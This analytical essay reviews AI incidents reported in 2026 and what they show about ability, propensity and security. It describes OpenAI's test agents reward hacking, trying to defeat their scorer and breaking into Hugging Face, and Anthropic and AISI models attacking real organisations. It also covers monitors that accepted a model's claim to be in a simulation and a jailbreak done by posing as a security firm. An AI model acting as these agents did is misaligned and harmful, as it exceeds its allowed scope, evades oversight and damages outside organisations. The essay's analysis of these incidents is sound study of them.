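Within hours, the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task, and they could have submitted it for full marks. But they had read the paper that describes ExploitGym, and they expected the scorer to check their transcripts and fail any agent that had not used the specified weakness. They spent the following days looking for ways to defeat this check, which OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

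Some agents organised the work. One agent with a large remaining budget took over the notes of another whose budget was running out, then sent hundreds of assignments. When Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random, nine had received work that came from this agent. Agents also joined experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but would give the others information about the scorer. Some agents tried to alter the records of their own actions, mostly to mislead the automated scorer, and several small trials succeeded.

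The agents turned to Hugging Face because it might hold records of other ExploitGym runs, which could show how the scorer worked. On July 10, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed online. On July 11, agents found ways into the company's production systems, and about 700 agents joined the attack. They ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Less than 13 hours after first running a command on one server, they had high-level access to several groups of machines.

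Early on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that an outside process stopped them. Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13 and disclosed the break-in on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI investigated only after an alert on July 19, when agents had broken into part of its own infrastructure, and found that it was the source of the attack. It told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public a day later.

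### Reward hacking as the cause

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour largely to reward hacking, which it also found when it reviewed the models' training. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full reward. In another, an agent had to make a social media post display a particular time, but the website had no setting for this. The agent gave itself greater control over the computer, used that control to change the time, and was also rewarded.

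An agent rewarded for getting round an obstacle becomes more likely to do so again. OpenAI found that this kind of out-of-bounds probing increased during one of the training runs that produced the research model. Nobody trained the model to attack companies, but it had learned from faulty exercises that another route may still earn reward when the proper one is closed.

Participation in the message board fits this explanation. The 198 unsolved tasks make up 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks discussed on the board. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them reason for longer. Both facts suggest that agents were most likely to break the rules after trying everything else. However, agents with solvable tasks also had less time to find the board, because they could finish and leave.

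Reward hacking is a weaker explanation for why some agents hurt their own chances in order to help others. An agent trying only to maximize its own score would have let another agent take the risk. OpenAI suggests that the models had carried over habits from exercises that rewarded cooperation with other agents. Many of the agents that volunteered also had little to lose, because they had concluded that the scorer would fail them anyway. One hesitated because it had a very large budget left, but finally wrote, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

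Accounts differ on what the agents were trying to get. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident*, written in July, describes an AI trying to get the answer key, and OpenAI's report also treats the attack as an attempt to steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues found that, of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, about 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% were mainly looking for solutions or other agents' records. Trying to learn about the scorer is a more troubling motive than stealing answers, because the agents already had a way to get the flag but lacked a way to make cheating look like honest work to the system checking them.

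### How much the investigators could check

Wijk and colleagues focused almost entirely on the week from July 7 to July 13. They had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not cover how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. The agreed scope also excluded the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

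For that week, they had the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' private reasoning. They estimate that this covers a bit over 90% of what agents did on the board. OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report, but they say that, except where noted, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They took no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000.

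A more serious weakness is that the three investigators gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack, because the transcripts often ran to millions of tokens each. These agents made mistakes that took the investigators some time to catch, and often adopted the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, they failed to make clear that an action was plainly malicious. The investigators found no lies but doubt they would have noticed any. The number of agents and messages is therefore more certain than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

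### Similar incidents at other organisations

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs that found three incidents, and the company later found a fourth. In each case, Anthropic had given a Claude model a hacking exercise with an invented target and told the model it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left internet access on.

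In the first incident, the invented target had the same name as a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database containing several hundred rows of its data. In the second, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in the main public store for Python software. Fifteen real systems installed it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database. In the third, an internal research model broke into another company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real. In the fourth, which took place in January, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abort its task.

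Anthropic changed its view of the cause. In July, it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as simulated. In September, it wrote that it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed.

Two experiments with Mythos 5 prompted the change. In the first, researchers showed fresh copies of the model individual pieces of evidence from the incident without the earlier history. These copies were much more likely than the original to conclude that the systems were real. In the second, researchers restarted the model partway through the incident with stronger signs that it was on the real internet. It acknowledged possible harm more readily but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way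 allowed it to continue, and that it was reckless about the consequences. The research model's decision to stop also looks less reassuring, because when researchers restarted that model, it usually continued the attack.

AISI deliberately gave the models it tested internet access. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts by seven models at a hacking challenge between July 25 and 28, with the developers' cyber filters switched off. In ten of the attempts, the models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

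Those runs included nine of Mythos 5's 43 (21%) and one of GPT-5.6 Sol's 35 (3%). If the runs were independent, a gap this large would occur by chance about one time in 50. But one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used, so some of the nine Mythos 5 runs probably influenced one another.

Meta and Google have also confirmed incidents. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) reports that a Meta model hacked one company, and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) reports that Gemini hacked three.

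| Test | What the model was told | Internet access | Who was harmed | Who noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents | Use only the specified weakness | Blocked, but agents broke through | Hugging Face, and users of two other services | Hugging Face, then OpenAI a week later |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | It was in a simulation with no internet | Open by mistake | Outside organisations | Anthropic, about seven months later |
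| Claude Opus 4.7 | The same | Open by mistake | A company with the same name as the invented target | Anthropic, in its July review |
| Claude Mythos 5 | The same | Open by mistake | A security company, and the owners of 14 other systems that ran the package | The software store removed the package, and Anthropic found the cause in July |
| Anthropic's research model | The same | Open by mistake | One company | Anthropic, in its July review |
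| AISI's test, mostly Claude Mythos 5 | Solve the challenge, with no instruction to avoid the internet | Open on purpose | AISI found no resulting harm, though agents targeted real people | The maintainer, and AISI's security team |

### What the incidents show about ability

The Hugging Face attack is the strongest evidence of ability among these cases. Unlike AISI's simulated networks, the target was a working company with people defending it. OpenAI's agents used previously unreported flaws to get into its production systems and kept some access for about two days before staff shut them out.

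However, Hugging Face was an easier target than many companies. Martin Alderson, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that it runs models and code that strangers upload, which gives an attacker far more places to try. The agents also started with valid credentials they had found online. A bank that runs only its own software would have had fewer openings, although some hospitals and small firms might have had easier ones.

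The number of agents also mattered. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several goals that no single agent of similar ability would have reached, even with much more time. Yet the group was often incompetent. Agents confidently predicted events that did not happen, overwrote one another's work, and in one case allowed about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the week that the investigators studied. A group like this can evidently be good at breaking into computers and still judge poorly whether a break-in is worthwhile.

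Anthropic's incidents add less evidence of dangerous capabilities, because its models got in through weak passwords and other basic flaws that many earlier systems could probably have exploited. The incidents matter because the models tried to get in.

### What they show about propensity

The measured rate of this behaviour depends heavily on what one counts. The six runs that Anthropic found in July were about 1 in 23,500 of those it reviewed, whereas AISI saw unsanctioned actions in about one in five runs of Mythos 5. Anthropic's figure includes large numbers of runs in which the model may have had no reason to look beyond its task. AISI gave its agents a hard challenge with an open connection, and in some runs a faulty prompt led them to think the challenge had no permitted solution. Neither figure shows how often models in general behave this way.

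The OpenAI case has the same problem. If there were 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board would be 6% of them, and the true share may be smaller. But of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% joined in. Agents that saw others attacking Hugging Face nearly always followed, so the 700 attackers amount to far fewer than 700 independent pieces of evidence. The incident shows that misbehaviour can spread very quickly among agents that can communicate, but it is weak evidence of how often misbehaviour starts.

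The agents' reasoning leaves little doubt that they recognised the limits of their task. One wrote that the user had authorised only the target server. Another justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it." Recognising these limits seldom changed what the agents did, though one declined to take part because the activity was malicious, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because this would be social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that tried.

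In its public summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI calls the models' actions misaligned with the goals of their tasks and stresses that the models lacked the instructions and monitoring that its products have. In early experiments after the incident, OpenAI repeated ExploitGym with the instructions and supporting software from its coding product and found that attacks on outside infrastructure could fall by a factor of more than 100.

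How reassuring a hundredfold reduction is depends on the starting rate and the number of uses. If, for illustration, agents attacked outside systems in 5% of impossible hacking tasks, the reduction would lower the rate to 1 in 2,000, or 500 attacks in a million such tasks. Few customers set tasks like these, and OpenAI's filters would block many of the attempts. But somebody who stole the model could leave out the measures that the reduction depends on.

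Newer models may be somewhat better. In Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation. It is therefore hard to say how they would have behaved on the real internet.

### What they show about security

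Developers' security can be assessed without guessing what a model believed. OpenAI had at least three chances to stop its agents before the attack: in late May, when a team saw them on the internet; on June 27, when staff traced an alert to the test; and on July 5, when staff discovered that something had taken over the package store. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for handling incidents did not grasp in early July how significant the message board was, and that the monitoring it has since installed would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

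Anthropic took months to discover its earliest incident, and neither of the two affected organisations it had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. AISI contained its incident within an hour of discovering it, but by then the agents had been acting on the open internet for up to three days.

One proposed remedy, which developers increasingly use, is to have one model read another's reasoning and flag bad behaviour. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on the Mythos 5 transcript, they missed the attack because they too accepted the model's argument that it was in a simulation. Monitors that judged and blocked actions as they happened were reliable in the same tests.

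### Whether the attack was a warning shot

A warning shot is an event that does limited harm but shows that a larger danger is real. OpenAI and many others have called the Hugging Face incident a warning shot, but they do not all have the same danger in mind.

Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) is about the danger of attacks on hospitals, banks and public utilities as capable systems become more widely available. OpenAI likewise expects that people will soon deliberately use groups of agents against companies. The case for concern about such attacks is strong because the Hugging Face incident showed that a group of agents can break into a real company. A criminal would not need the agents to misbehave, since attacking would be their assigned task.

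Others see a warning that people could lose control of AI systems altogether. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* argues that this is already beginning to happen. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence that the incident is "a major warning shot" and may be the last one. Cotra also considers it more than halfway to a takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people.

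Agents that were supposed to be isolated found one another, divided up the work, escaped onto the internet, collected credentials and later gained administrator access to some of their developer's systems. None of them told a human. OpenAI did not know what was happening for eleven days after the new message board appeared. Platformer quotes the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought readers would have dismissed the story as "too on the nose" if it had been published as fiction.

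But "halfway" implies a distance that nobody can measure, and the steps the agents did not take may be the hardest. They were pursuing a test score and showed no ambition to hold power. Wijk and colleagues found only rare, weak signs that the agents tried to hide from people, as opposed to automated checks. The agents did not move their models onto computers beyond OpenAI's reach, and OpenAI was able to shut the models down and lock them away. A group that wanted to take over would have to keep going while people who knew about it tried to stop it. Only Hugging Face opposed these agents in that way, and it locked them out.

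The economist Tyler Cowen drew a more reassuring conclusion from how little damage the agents did, but Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, disputed it. By Bayes' rule, the limited damage is strong evidence that the agents were harmless only if harmless agents would be much more likely than dangerous ones to do so little damage. It is weak evidence about their ability, because they were trying to get information, and destruction would not have helped. One of them could have deleted or restarted Hugging Face's machines but chose not to, citing the ethical risk. The limited damage is better evidence about propensity. It counts against the idea that these models cause harm for its own sake, which few people believed, but not against the idea that they will cause harm when it serves a task.

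Cowen's inference also applies only to the agents of July 2026. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls earlier arguments that AI would be dangerous only if someone could "magically" obtain vast computing power or eliminate models' errors. Companies then made a lot of progress on both by ordinary means. If the damage was limited because the agents lacked some ability, that is reassuring only until a model has it.

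### Whether people are blaming the wrong thing

Many security specialists see these incidents as a more familiar problem, a failure of containment. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar calls the OpenAI incident "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and thinks the outcome of such cases still depends on long-established security practice. Anthropic agrees that its own incidents would not have happened if the tests had been isolated as intended.

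McKerchar is right about what would have stopped the attacks, but the models' behaviour still matters, because many models would have left an open connection alone. The OpenAI case also fits the containment account less well than Anthropic's cases do. Anthropic's models used connections that were already open, while OpenAI's agents found new flaws in the barrier. If containment is the main protection, it has to hold against systems that are getting better at finding such flaws.

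The attack was real. Hugging Face reported the break-in five days before OpenAI announced its role, and outside investigators later read the transcripts. Some critics still suspect hype. Alderson asked whether the episode was a runaway agent or "a very bad marketing stunt", and the security researcher Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that OpenAI's announcement was publicity first and an admission second. OpenAI did have a reason to seek publicity, since its chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington the following week to press for the quick release of its latest model.

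Hutchins also remarked that a person who had done the same thing would have had lawyers write the statement. This complaint is harder to dismiss, because headlines about an AI that "went rogue" draw attention away from the people who switched off the filters and restarted the test two days after finding a break-in. OpenAI is responsible for those decisions, but that doesn't settle how dangerous the agents are. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* complains that few people seemed ready to face what the attack implied.

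### Evidence that would tell these readings apart

If the incidents were mainly a security failure, they should become rare once developers isolate their tests and monitor them properly. An attack by a released model during an ordinary task, with its normal safeguards in place, would be strong evidence against that explanation, as would a second escape from one of the rebuilt test environments. A long period without either would support it, but only if someone was checking for such incidents, since Anthropic's first one went unnoticed from January to August.

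Developers could more easily test whether impossible tasks lead to attacks by running the same agents on tasks they know to be solvable. If the attacks almost disappeared, faulty tests would be the main cause. AISI's results already suggest that some attacks would remain, because some of its agents acted against outsiders even when they had the instructions they needed to solve the challenge properly.

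Clear prohibitions might help in some cases. Anthropic's prompts did not specify which systems were off limits, and when researchers added hints that the attack was unauthorised, Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often. But OpenAI's agents were told to use only one weakness and went to great lengths to get round that instruction. Testers could also give agents an easy way to report misconduct to a person. Some of OpenAI's agents wrote that they had nobody to notify, and it would be useful to know whether having someone to notify would have changed what they did.

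Cotra's reading depends most on what agents do once their task is over. An agent that is only reward hacking should stop when it has its score. OpenAI could have told some of the agents that the scorer would accept the flag they already had, then watched whether they submitted it and stopped. If an agent kept collecting credentials or tried to keep itself running after its task had ended, that would be evidence of a goal beyond the test.

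Nobody has reported such an agent from these incidents, but some of what the agents made remained after they stopped. On July 19, agents running a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. A group of agents may therefore be able to continue a project even if each one works only on its own task and then stops. Investigators need records from well before and after an attack to find out how common this is. Anthropic has agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of its own incidents, which should let METR look for this kind of continuation.

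## Records of criminals and states using AI

Criminals and government hackers ask models to attack outsiders, which nobody did in those incidents. Their cases show what happens when real attackers use AI against real victims. But these cases have no control group, and most of what is known about them comes from organisations that each see only part of an attack.

Developers can read the requests an attacker sends to their models, so they know best what the model did. They may never learn what the attacker stole, and they see nothing if the attacker runs an open-weight model on a private computer. Victims and the security firms they hire see the damage, but often have to guess from the speed and pattern of the traffic whether a person or an agent caused it. Once police have a suspect, they can seize the suspect's devices and read the chat history, which can give the fullest account of a single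 case. National cyber agencies collect reports from many victims and can spot trends, though they often withhold details.

Developers, security firms and victims also have reasons to describe an attack in a certain way. A developer that exposes an attack shows that it is vigilant and that its product is powerful. Security firms sell protection, so they benefit when threats seem serious. A victim may prefer to blame advanced AI than to admit to a weak password.

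### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) reports that in mid-September 2025 the company detected a group using Claude Code, its programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The targets were large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and some of the intrusions succeeded, according to The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025). The attackers got past Claude's safeguards by pretending to be a security firm testing defences. According to *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*, a summary by the law firm Paul, Weiss, Claude carried out 80 to 90% of the operation independently.

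If that figure is a share of working time, people did only 10 to 20% of the work, and the same staff could run five to ten times as many operations. If it is a share of actions, it is weaker evidence of saved labor, because an agent may run thousands of trivial commands while a person makes the few decisions that matter. Anthropic reported that people chose the targets and approved the main steps.

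Many security researchers were sceptical. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told Ars Technica that he didn't believe attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else could. Others compared Claude with hacking toolkits that had existed for years. Critics also complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, technical traces (such as internet addresses) that help other defenders look for the same attacker.

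The last complaint is fair, because without such traces outsiders could not confirm who the attackers were or how many break-ins succeeded. But the traces would not have shown how much of the work Claude did, since the best evidence of that is in Anthropic's own logs. Anthropic admitted that Claude sometimes overstated its findings and claimed to have login details that did not work. That admission makes Anthropic's account a little more credible, because a company that only wanted to advertise its model would have left it out.

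AISI's tests suggest that the sceptics were partly right. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released later that September, could reliably complete only cyber tasks that take an expert about 16 minutes. A model like that could hardly have run a long espionage campaign alone. It could have done many short jobs while people connected them, which would fit both Anthropic's percentage and the sceptics' experience of the models.

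Even if every detail is correct, the case doesn't show how much Claude added. A state-sponsored group can presumably break into some of its targets without AI, and nobody outside the group knows how many of these 30 it would have reached anyway.

### The rise of autumn 2026

For much of 2026, officials expected a wave of AI-assisted attacks that they had not yet observed. On September 22, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) noted that software makers had been issuing security fixes at record rates but that attacks had not risen comparably. On November 3, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had still not observed a matching rise.

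Three weeks later, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) announced that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, so the rise had apparently been under way while experts were still waiting for it. Victims take time to discover a break-in and agencies take time to collect reports, so when experts say they have seen no increase, their information may already be weeks out of date.

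The NCSC attributes the incidents to "agentic offensive frameworks", programs built for authorised security tests that give a model hacking tools and guide it through an attack. Attackers run them on cheap open models or on illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the security firm CrowdStrike is following dozens of groups that increasingly leave decisions to AI agents. One attacker gave an agent the name of a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked it to find a way in. The agent found and exploited a flaw within 90 minutes.

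Neither the NCSC's announcement nor CrowdStrike's account gives the number of attacks. The most detailed public figures come from Japan, where companies must report leaks of personal information to a government commission within three to five days of discovering them. Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026) and Xinhua's *Personal data of cumulative 260 mln people compromised in Japan since April* (2026) give the commission's counts, which readers can easily convert to daily rates.

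| Period | Reports | Reports a day |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 to March 2026 | 1,256 | 3.4 |
| April to June 2026 | fewer than 200 a month | under 6.7 |
| September 2026 | 303 | 10.1 |
| October 1 to 16, 2026 | 830 | 51.9 |

The October rate is at least 7.8 times the spring rate and about five times the September rate. An increase this large is very unlikely to be chance, but its cause is less clear. *Double Trouble* states only that many of the breaches "are thought" to involve AI, and does not count those in which investigators found evidence of it.

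The number of reports may also have risen much faster than the number of attacks, because many companies store customers' data with the same outside provider. *Data Breaches via Outsourced Services Surge in Japan* (2026) describes a November 13 attack on one of these providers, Plaid, that led to breaches affecting about 2,200 companies. If each company filed a report, that one attack would produce more reports than the commission received from April to mid-October (2,094). The attack came after the October figures, but similar ones may have inflated them. MM Research Institute, in a private survey, counted 237 breaches in all of November, compared with the commission's 830 in half of October. The two counts may use different definitions, so the gap doesn't mean that attacks fell.

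Publicity could also have played a part. A company that reads about break-ins at its competitors may check its own systems and find an intrusion from months earlier. But the commission's figures exclude financial and telecommunications firms, so they miss some of the most attractive targets.

The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (December 5, 2026) warns of campaigns against critical infrastructure around the world since at least October. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's term for all AI, so the title doesn't imply that the attackers have anything more advanced than current models. The FBI published about 100 internet addresses linked to the activity, which defenders can check against their own records.

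The announcement also lists typical signs by which investigators recognise an AI-assisted attack: very fast decisions, quick changes to failed requests, and immediate use of newly found login details. One popular framework, ARTEX, sometimes leaves its name in file names or network traffic. Investigators could mistake ordinary automated tools for AI, because those tools are also fast, and could miss an attacker who used a chatbot only to plan the attack, because that would leave none of these signs.

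The FBI gave no count of incidents and named no victims or culprits. Skinner (2026), in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government*, adds that the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools. Industry evidence supports this. Kobie (2026), in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*, writes that 16 security companies surveyed by Reuters reported increases in breaches of 30% to 100%. These firms benefit from alarm, but some are turning customers away, which a firm that only wanted more business would not do.

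An increase of 30% to 100% is still much smaller than Japan's. Attackers may have targeted Japan unusually heavily, or the Japanese figures may count the same attacks several times. All of these sources show an increase in attacks in the autumn, but they differ on its size.

### Attacks that might have happened anyway

An attack that used AI might have happened without it. Criminals also use email and mobile phones, and nobody would measure the harm done by mobile phones by counting the criminals who carry one. To know how many attacks AI is responsible for, one would need

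*A* = *T* − *T*₀,

where *T* is the total number of attacks and *T*₀ is the number that would have happened in the same period without AI. The number of attacks that used AI doesn't appear in the formula, although it is the number that threat reports usually give.

Suppose police used to record 100 break-ins a month and now find signs of AI in 60 a month. If the total is still 100, the criminals may have just changed tools. If the total is 160, AI or something else may have caused the additional 60. AI could have had a large effect even if the total is unchanged, because better defences might otherwise have reduced it to 70.

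In Japan the total rose by at least 45 reports a day, so criminals merely switching tools cannot explain the increase. But *T*₀ may have changed as well. When a software maker publishes a fix, attackers can study it to learn what the flaw was and attack organisations that haven't installed it. Software makers published record numbers of fixes in 2026, largely because AI was helping to find flaws. AI may therefore have led to some of the new attacks even though the attackers didn't use it.

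Researchers can't randomly give AI to half of the world's criminals, but some observations would come close to a comparison:

1. **Attackers do what they could not do before.** If a gang known only for simple fraud began breaking into well-defended networks, its own past would serve as the comparison.
2. **The cost per victim falls.** Seized chat logs and payment records could show how many hours and how much money a group spent on each victim before and after it adopted AI.
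3. **Novices succeed at expert tasks.** Police would need to establish both that a suspect lacked the skill and that the model supplied it.
4. **Attacks increase only where agents are useful.** If agents are the cause, break-ins through exposed websites should rise much more than thefts by employees or losses of laptops.
5. **Attacks fall when attackers lose access.** A developer that bans a group could work with security firms to see whether the group slows down.

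The Argentine case looks like an example of the third. Eric Loui of CrowdStrike stressed how rudimentary the attacker's instructions were, and the attacker didn't tell the model what to look for or how to look for it. But an expert might also have given short instructions to save time, so they don't show that the attacker lacked skill.

The removal of ARTEX from the code-hosting site GitHub was a possible test of the fifth. ThreatRoundup's *FBI* (2026), a summary of news coverage, reports that it happened on October 8. If attacks had then dropped sharply, that would have been good evidence that the tool was driving them. But people had already copied it. An internet scan found 8,427 ARTEX control panels between June and late November, and 7,596 of them first appeared after the removal. Some belong to researchers and professional testers, so the figure doesn't measure criminal use, but it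 does show that the removal did not cut off access. A better test would be for a company that controls its model to ban one group.

### Faster and cheaper, but not novel

None of the weaknesses that attackers exploited were new, and Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the NCSC's view that the tools the agents use "provide no new capability the typical threat actor would have access to". But the agency also says the frameworks provide "an uplift in capability". Both statements can be true because the tools are ordinary, while a model that runs them works faster than a person, searches more thoroughly, adjusts at once when something fails, and is cheap to run on many targets.

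Lower costs can matter a great deal even if every attack uses an old method. Suppose an attack on a small firm takes a skilled criminal two days, which the criminal values at $1,000. One attempt in 20 succeeds and brings in $10,000, so the average return is $500, and the criminal leaves small firms alone. An agent with the same success rate that costs $50 an attempt would make an average profit of $450. Thousands of firms that were never worth attacking would become profitable targets.

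An ability can meet the CSIS definition of "significantly dangerous" through speed or scale alone, even if it is not new. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, similarly warned that attackers could now exploit long-tolerated weaknesses on a huge scale.

The agency thinks that good security practice would prevent nearly everything it has seen, so organisations that follow such practice should be fairly safe from these attacks. But many organisations, possibly including hospitals and local councils, have failed for years to fix the known weaknesses that the attacks exploit, so we can't infer from the agency's finding how much damage there will be.

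The finding may also depend on which attacks people notice. The NCSC describes the frameworks as noisy, meaning they generate a lot of suspicious traffic. An attacker who used AI to find an unknown flaw and then worked slowly and quietly would be much less likely to appear in its reports. The agency warns that future frameworks may be stealthier.

It is unclear how long attackers will keep this advantage. Defenders can use the same models to find their own weaknesses, and the record number of fixes suggests that they do. Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the US National Security Agency, compares the coming years to a forest fire that does widespread damage but also clears the undergrowth that made it so dangerous. Dave Chismon of the NCSC expects AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

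The autumn's records are therefore good evidence that AI makes ordinary cybercrime cheaper and more frequent, though the size of the effect is unknown. They are weaker evidence about disasters such as a long power cut. The FBI's warning covers critical infrastructure, but the known effects so far are outages, stolen data and compromised systems.

### Biological and chemical attacks

No public case shows a chatbot helping someone carry out a large biological or chemical attack. The closest documented cases involve explosives and ordinary medicines, and in each the chatbot seems to have contributed little.

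On January 1, 2025, Matthew Livelsberger, a US Army special forces soldier, blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. Police found that he had asked ChatGPT about explosives and firearms. OpenAI said the answers contained publicly available information and warnings against illegal activity. As a special forces soldier, Livelsberger also already had far more relevant training than most people.

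In May 2025, a man bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, and the FBI found that he had researched explosives with an AI chat program. Prosecutors charged another man with sending him large amounts of a chemical used in the bomb. The program may have made the bomber's research faster, but he still had to obtain the materials.

Police in Seoul reported in February 2026 that a woman accused of killing two men with drugged drinks had asked ChatGPT whether sedatives taken with alcohol could kill. The questions gave police evidence of intent, but sedatives already come with a warning about taking them with alcohol.

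In all three cases, the attacker could have found the same information with a search engine, so the model probably added almost no risk. However, police are most likely to find a chat history when someone has used a well-known service under their own account. A careful attacker with an open-weight model might leave no history. The cases also omit people who gave up after a model refused, so the public record may miss some of the harm models contribute to and some of the harm they prevent.

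### What quiet years can show

It is tempting to argue that chatbots have been widely available for years, nobody has used one to cause a biological catastrophe, and the danger must therefore be small. The argument is weak because such catastrophes would be rare even if the danger were serious. If an event has a chance *q* of happening each year, and the years are independent, the chance that it doesn't happen in *n* years is

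(1 − *q*)^*n*.

For a yearly chance of 2%, three quiet years have a probability of 0.98 × 0.98 × 0.98, or about 94%.

| Yearly chance | No event in 3 years | No event in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97% | 90% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% |
| 30% | 34% | 3% |

A 2% yearly chance of a catastrophe would be alarming, since it adds up to about 64% over 50 years. Yet even at that rate, three years without a catastrophe would be very likely. An observer who initially thought yearly chances of 2% and 0.2% were equally likely should, after three such years, lower the probability of the higher figure only from 50% to about 49%. At 2% a year, it would take nearly 150 years for the chance of having seen no catastrophe to fall to 1 in 20.

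Years without a catastrophe do count against extreme warnings. If the observer had thought annual risks of 30% and 0.2% equally likely, three such years should lower the probability of the higher figure from 50% to about 26%. Anyone who expected chatbots to cause a catastrophe almost immediately should have changed their mind by now.

The calculation assumes that the yearly chance of an attack stays the same, but models have improved quickly. If only models from the past six months can help an attacker much, only those six months are relevant, and at 2% a year there was a 99% chance that they would pass without an attack. An attacker who began work with one of those models might also need more than six months to finish.

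A quiet period is much better evidence when the events are common. Cyberattacks happen every day, so when officials in September saw no unusual rise, that was evidence about the preceding months. It was still a poor guide to the following weeks, when reports in Japan increased fivefold.

Serious attempts should be more common than catastrophes, so counting attempts would show a change in risk sooner. Suppose one attempt in 50 succeeds and there is one attempt a year on average. The yearly chance of a catastrophe is then about 2%, so three years without one would be unremarkable. Three years without an attempt would happen only about 5% of the time. If AI increased the number of attempts to four a year, police who could detect them would probably notice within a few years, whereas the change might not be clear from the number of catastrophes for decades. Some attempts appear in developers'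 records as suspicious requests and others in police records as purchases or arrests, so a useful count would have to combine the two.

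## Predictions and thresholds stated in advance

A count of attempted attacks is more persuasive if somebody has said beforehand how many would be alarming. Without that threshold, a worried reader can treat 40 reports as the start of a wave of attacks, and a sceptic can reply that the police are looking harder. Both could have said the same about 20 reports or 80.

A warning sign is stronger evidence of danger if an observer names it in advance than if they pick it out afterward. Suppose that 20 alarming things could happen in a year, and that each has an independent 5% chance of happening even if the danger isn't real. There is then a 64% chance that at least one of them happens. Consider an observer who starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that the danger is real. If they wait until December and point to whichever sign appeared, they should raise their estimate only to about 8%, even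 if a real danger would guarantee at least one sign. If they had instead picked one sign in January, with a 60% chance of appearing if the danger is real, seeing it should raise their estimate to about 39%, and not seeing it should lower their estimate to about 2%.

Sceptics should also state their predictions in advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, recalls that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, was one of the few people to foresee AI's recent success in mathematics. Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, and Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Marcus was clearly wrong about mathematics, and this is easy to see because both men stated their views in advance. The mathematical results don't settle his separate doubts about how AI would cause human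 extinction.

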